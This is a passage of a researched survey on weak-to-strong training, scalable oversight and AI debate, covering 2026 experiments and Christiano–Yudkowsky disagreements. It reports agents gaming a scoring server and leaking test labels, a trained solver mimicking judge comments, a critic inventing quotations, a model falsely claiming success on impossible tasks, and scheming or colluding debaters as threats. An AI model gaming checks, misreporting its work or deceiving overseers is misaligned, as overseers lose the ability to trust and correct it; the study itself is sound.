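The student's prior knowledge also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained language models by reinforcement learning with scarce examples, noisy rewards or proxy rewards. In models that generalised, training reward and test performance rose together for a long time. Models whose reward quickly reached its maximum had mostly memorised. One small Llama model failed in all three settings, then succeeded after more pretraining on the subject and training on worked examples of reasoning.

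### Using fewer labels, or none

If wrong labels cause most of the damage, removing them should help. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from the weak model's internal activity, whether each of its answers was right. They then trained the student only on the answers with the highest estimates. In the multiple-choice example above, this raised the student's score from 86.0% to 87.1%, level with training on correct labels. On those tests, filtered labels did significantly worse than correct ones in only two of eight model pairs. But training the filter required correct answers to a related set of questions, and the filter worked less well on a different kind of task.

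Some methods use no labels. They use the pretrained model to search for the set of answers that is most coherent as a whole. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), several of these methods have matched training on correct labels, because the pretrained model already contains the information that labels would supply.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests make such methods look better than they are. In those tests, truth is the most prominent difference between the answers, the training data are balanced and every question has a definite answer. For each feature, they built datasets that lacked it, and they tried both label-free methods and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of doing well on hard ones. None performed reliably on any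 of the three challenges, and combining methods only partly helped. So even if a model knows the truth, training may draw out some other property that stands out more.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to have AI find better weak-to-strong methods. They used a small open model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise another with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, which is similar to the reward modelling on which the 2023 methods had done badly. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

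Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results and code, and a remote server returned a PGR for each set of predictions they submitted. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Without the different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. They also did worse when given a fixed workflow.

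Most of the ideas were simple enough for the researchers to follow. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, used the strong model's own preference to estimate how likely each weak label was to be right, then trained the model on the corrected labels. Another scored 0.93, partly by rewarding the strong model for keeping the same preference when the two answers swapped places.

The researchers then tried the two best methods on new tasks in which the models judged whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much poorer on code.

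They also tried one of the top methods, which corrects labels, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and suspected that they had not drawn those preferences out well. A single trial of one method doesn't show that the approach fails on large models, but the near-perfect score comes from one task and one pair of small models.

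The agents also gamed the scoring, a case of reward hacking. Some found ways to get answers without the supervisor. On mathematics, they used the fact that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and on code, they ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others kept whichever of many near-identical training runs happened to score best, or used changes in their score to work out the correct labels for individual test questions. The researchers had predicted none of this, and the agents found new tricks after each fix. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

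The study could not have run without correct labels. The fully supervised student had to train on them, and the server needed them to calculate each score. The agents never saw the labels directly, but they could submit as often as they liked, and every score told them something about the right answers. In real oversight of superhuman work, nobody would have those labels, so there would be no PGR to improve. (If people did have them, they could simply train on them.)

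Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single, objective measure of success. The hope is that agents can find methods on tasks with known answers, and that people can then use those methods to train models on vaguer tasks, such as planning research projects. The methods would then have to work on tasks where nobody can check whether they worked. The results on code and Sonnet 4 show that a method can fail to transfer even between tasks that people can score.

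In a follow-up study, Anthropic had a weaker model design the training for a stronger one rather than label its data. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5's training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a set of safety tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts from the wider project. The project used existing benchmarks for scoring, so the agents could work only on failures that people already knew how to measure.

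## The sceptics' case and the evidence on the disputed points

The best-known sceptic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about AI alignment since the early 2000s. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the 2018 paper on debate, at a research conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

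In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a 2018 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that a model would imitate a person closely enough for amplification to work, since small differences could matter a great deal once many copies work together. He also doubted that a system made of aligned parts would itself be aligned, because no single part has to understand what the whole is doing.

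Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that a system trained on people's ratings learns their systematic errors, and that two very intelligent AI debaters might cooperate instead of exposing each other's lies. It adds that developers usually learn from failures, but could not learn from one that killed everybody.

Debate rewards each AI system for exposing flaws in the other's arguments. This helps only if the systems try to win, and Yudkowsky expects advanced systems to have goals of their own.

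Irving doesn't think the problem is solved either. He co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that debate and similar methods may not work for judging whether an AI system is safe. Irving and Yudkowsky seem to disagree mainly about whether further research can fix this.

### Does help make judges more accurate?

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. On the QuALITY reading test, short debates did not make people more accurate. Later debates did help when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that this advantage shrinks when the judge can see the story too, so the debaters may have helped partly by finding the right passages. But a person supervising a stronger AI may have all the relevant text and still be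 unable to tell whether an answer is right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the technology. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

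| Judge and method | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41 | 58 |
| People, consultancy | 51 | 49 |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85 | 79 |

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Consultancy did not significantly change people's accuracy, while debate raised it from 41.3% to 57.6%. If debate had no effect, a change at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

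The result is encouraging but modest. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments over five experiments, but the main comparison used only some of them. The percentages are what 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92 would give. Guessing between two statements would be right half the time, so people finished only about eight points above chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. When the final question was about a related statement instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

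*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, also grouped judges by what they already believed. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, and those with mainstream beliefs gained the most.

AI judges did less well in Carro and colleagues' tests. Debate significantly helped GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, and in most settings AI judges showed no gain comparable to the human judges'. Those two models were right 85% of the time before reading anything, so they were not novices. Voting and discussion among several AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy either. When panels of similar judges discussed a question, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

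Consultancy was also easy to beat here, because the consultant argued for the false statement half the time. Elasky and colleagues made the comparison fairer by having the consultant write and defend its own solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, rather than an answer someone else had chosen. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

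In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In those pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

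In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the work less once they had a critique to read, and tended to report the critic's objections without testing them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same researchers, describes debate as helping only when the judge has a minimum level of ability. Five pairings are too few to tell these explanations apart, but if the judge does need that ability, debate may fail where supervisors most need it.

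Research code is closer to the work that AI companies will want to check. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate gave little or no benefit over a single AI judge for detecting sabotage in such code.

### Does the judge hold up in training?

A judge that does well in a test may still be fooled once a model trains to win its approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did not change during training. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

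In the version without debate, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight separate times on whether the final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a critique of the solution before the judge voted. Bob's reward was the share of votes against Alice, and the model learned from both roles.

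Without debate, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's. These appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two:

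(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

This measures the performance gap recovered, but its baseline is the best result without debate, whereas "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" uses the weak supervisor's own accuracy. The calculation also rests on only three training runs without debate, four with debate and one with correct answers.

Two percentage points is a small gain. The more useful result is that accuracy under debate stayed near its peak as training continued, because someone without the correct answers would not know when to stop and could easily train the version without debate past its peak.

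Bob also exploited the judge's preference for long critiques. In early trials his critiques grew longer and longer, and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training will usually teach the players to fool the judge. But a limit of 150 words can prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

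Bob did not become an honest critic even with the limit. When instructed to confirm correct solutions, he still learned to attack nearly all of them because his reward depended on doing so. Some of his objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict. He improved only slowly, although another test showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Irving's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the judge recognising a good refutation, which this judge often failed to do.

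Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a smaller model and easier mathematics problems. Their solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). That may explain part of the difference, but Bob behaved much the same way before the word limits were introduced. Both experiments suggest that a critic will exploit a weak judge if the rules allow it.

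Whether the critic needs training is also disputed. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. Gould and colleagues (2026) had models generate many answers, kept those that did best with the judge, and found that improving the critic added little. The two results may not conflict, because choosing among answers applies much weaker pressure than training does.

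### What happens as the gap grows

Kenton and colleagues used a judge that was not much weaker than the model it supervised. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems, compared with 77.3% for the model trained on correct answers. When they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, debate protected it much less well. One debater, Bob, invented quotations from his opponent Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, she spent part of her reply accusing Bob in capital letters, but her accuracy returned nearly to the level reached with the normal judge.

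In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the gap in ability between an overseer and the model it oversees affects oversight. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a simulation in which an AI might try to escape control. They rated the models' general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead can expect to score about 91%. At a gap of 400 points, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other games. Success fell further as the gap widened.

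One response is to chain overseers so that each model supervises one only slightly more capable than itself. But each added link is another place the chain can fail. If ten links each work 95% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works about 60% of the time.

AI critics also improve as models do. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were better at criticising answers, but their own answers were also harder to criticise. The outcome for much more capable systems depends on whether the ability to criticise answers grows faster than the difficulty of criticising them, and results from today's models don't settle that.

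The sceptics' worry about hidden goals is harder to test. Kenton and colleagues instructed a model, Alice, to give wrong answers, and through training with debate it learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a relatively mild test. A model can easily learn to ignore an instruction in a prompt when following it reduces reward, but a model that had learned a different goal might behave well in training and pursue that goal later.

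### Research that people cannot check

Many AI researchers hope to have AI do alignment research, as Anthropic's automated researchers did on a problem with a clear score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if the AI never tries to sabotage the work. Someone must eventually estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can measure that directly, because it would mean putting the model where it could do serious harm and watching what it did, so researchers have to judge how much they can conclude from indirect evidence such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

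People often misjudge work that is hard to evaluate, and Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to find than those in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a secret test "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Some arguments may be beyond human understanding. Bowkis and colleagues note that models already misreport their work on hard tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples when OpenAI gave it impossible coding tasks.

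Correct papers can still lead to a wrong conclusion if their evidence overlaps. Suppose a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each of ten papers doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 and the risk falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, they may count as little more than one paper. The odds would then be about 2 to 1, leaving a 33% chance that the model is scheming. This kind of overlap may be common and hard to see in papers written by copies of one AI system, because the copies share their training and are likely to share assumptions.

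Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects its errors. Physicists, for example, believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. In alignment, however, an error might be discovered only after developers had released a dangerous system.

Assisted judging should in principle help with this, but Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. Some parts of the assessment will still require difficult judgments, such as how far an experiment on a weaker model applies to a stronger one. And existing methods cannot satisfactorily recombine parts whose uncertainties are linked. In the example above, the conclusion could be wrong even if each of the ten papers survived a debate. Prover-estimator debate requires probabilities for claims in combination, which makes it a more promising starting point, but nobody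 has shown that it works on evidence like this.

Despite this objection, splitting a task still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues regard it as an open question how often that is true of alignment research.

### Christiano's view in late 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF, amplification and debate, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. In a November 2026 interview, he estimated about a one-in-three chance that developers would build superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%.

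According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. This resembles the plan Bowkis and colleagues warn about, since people would have to judge whether the solution was right.

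Even if each approach will probably fail, the chance that at least one works may be good. Two independent approaches with a 40% chance each would give a 64% chance that at least one works. But most of these approaches rely on human judgment somewhere, so they could fail together.

### Use by AI companies

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was "no documented case" of frontier AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. That appears to be right for debate and amplification. Kenton and colleagues describe their debate training at Google DeepMind as an early step. However, a company could be using such methods without disclosing it.

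The claim is less clear for simpler kinds of help. OpenAI wrote in *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024) that it was starting to build AI critiques into how people rate its models' answers. That is assisted judging, but the announcement doesn't show that the critiques ever became a regular part of training.

Companies also use AI to check AI in everyday work, with less protection than a debate would offer. Bodkin and colleagues cite the pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon, who said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read what another has produced. Roon said that people were still reading the code one or two model generations earlier.
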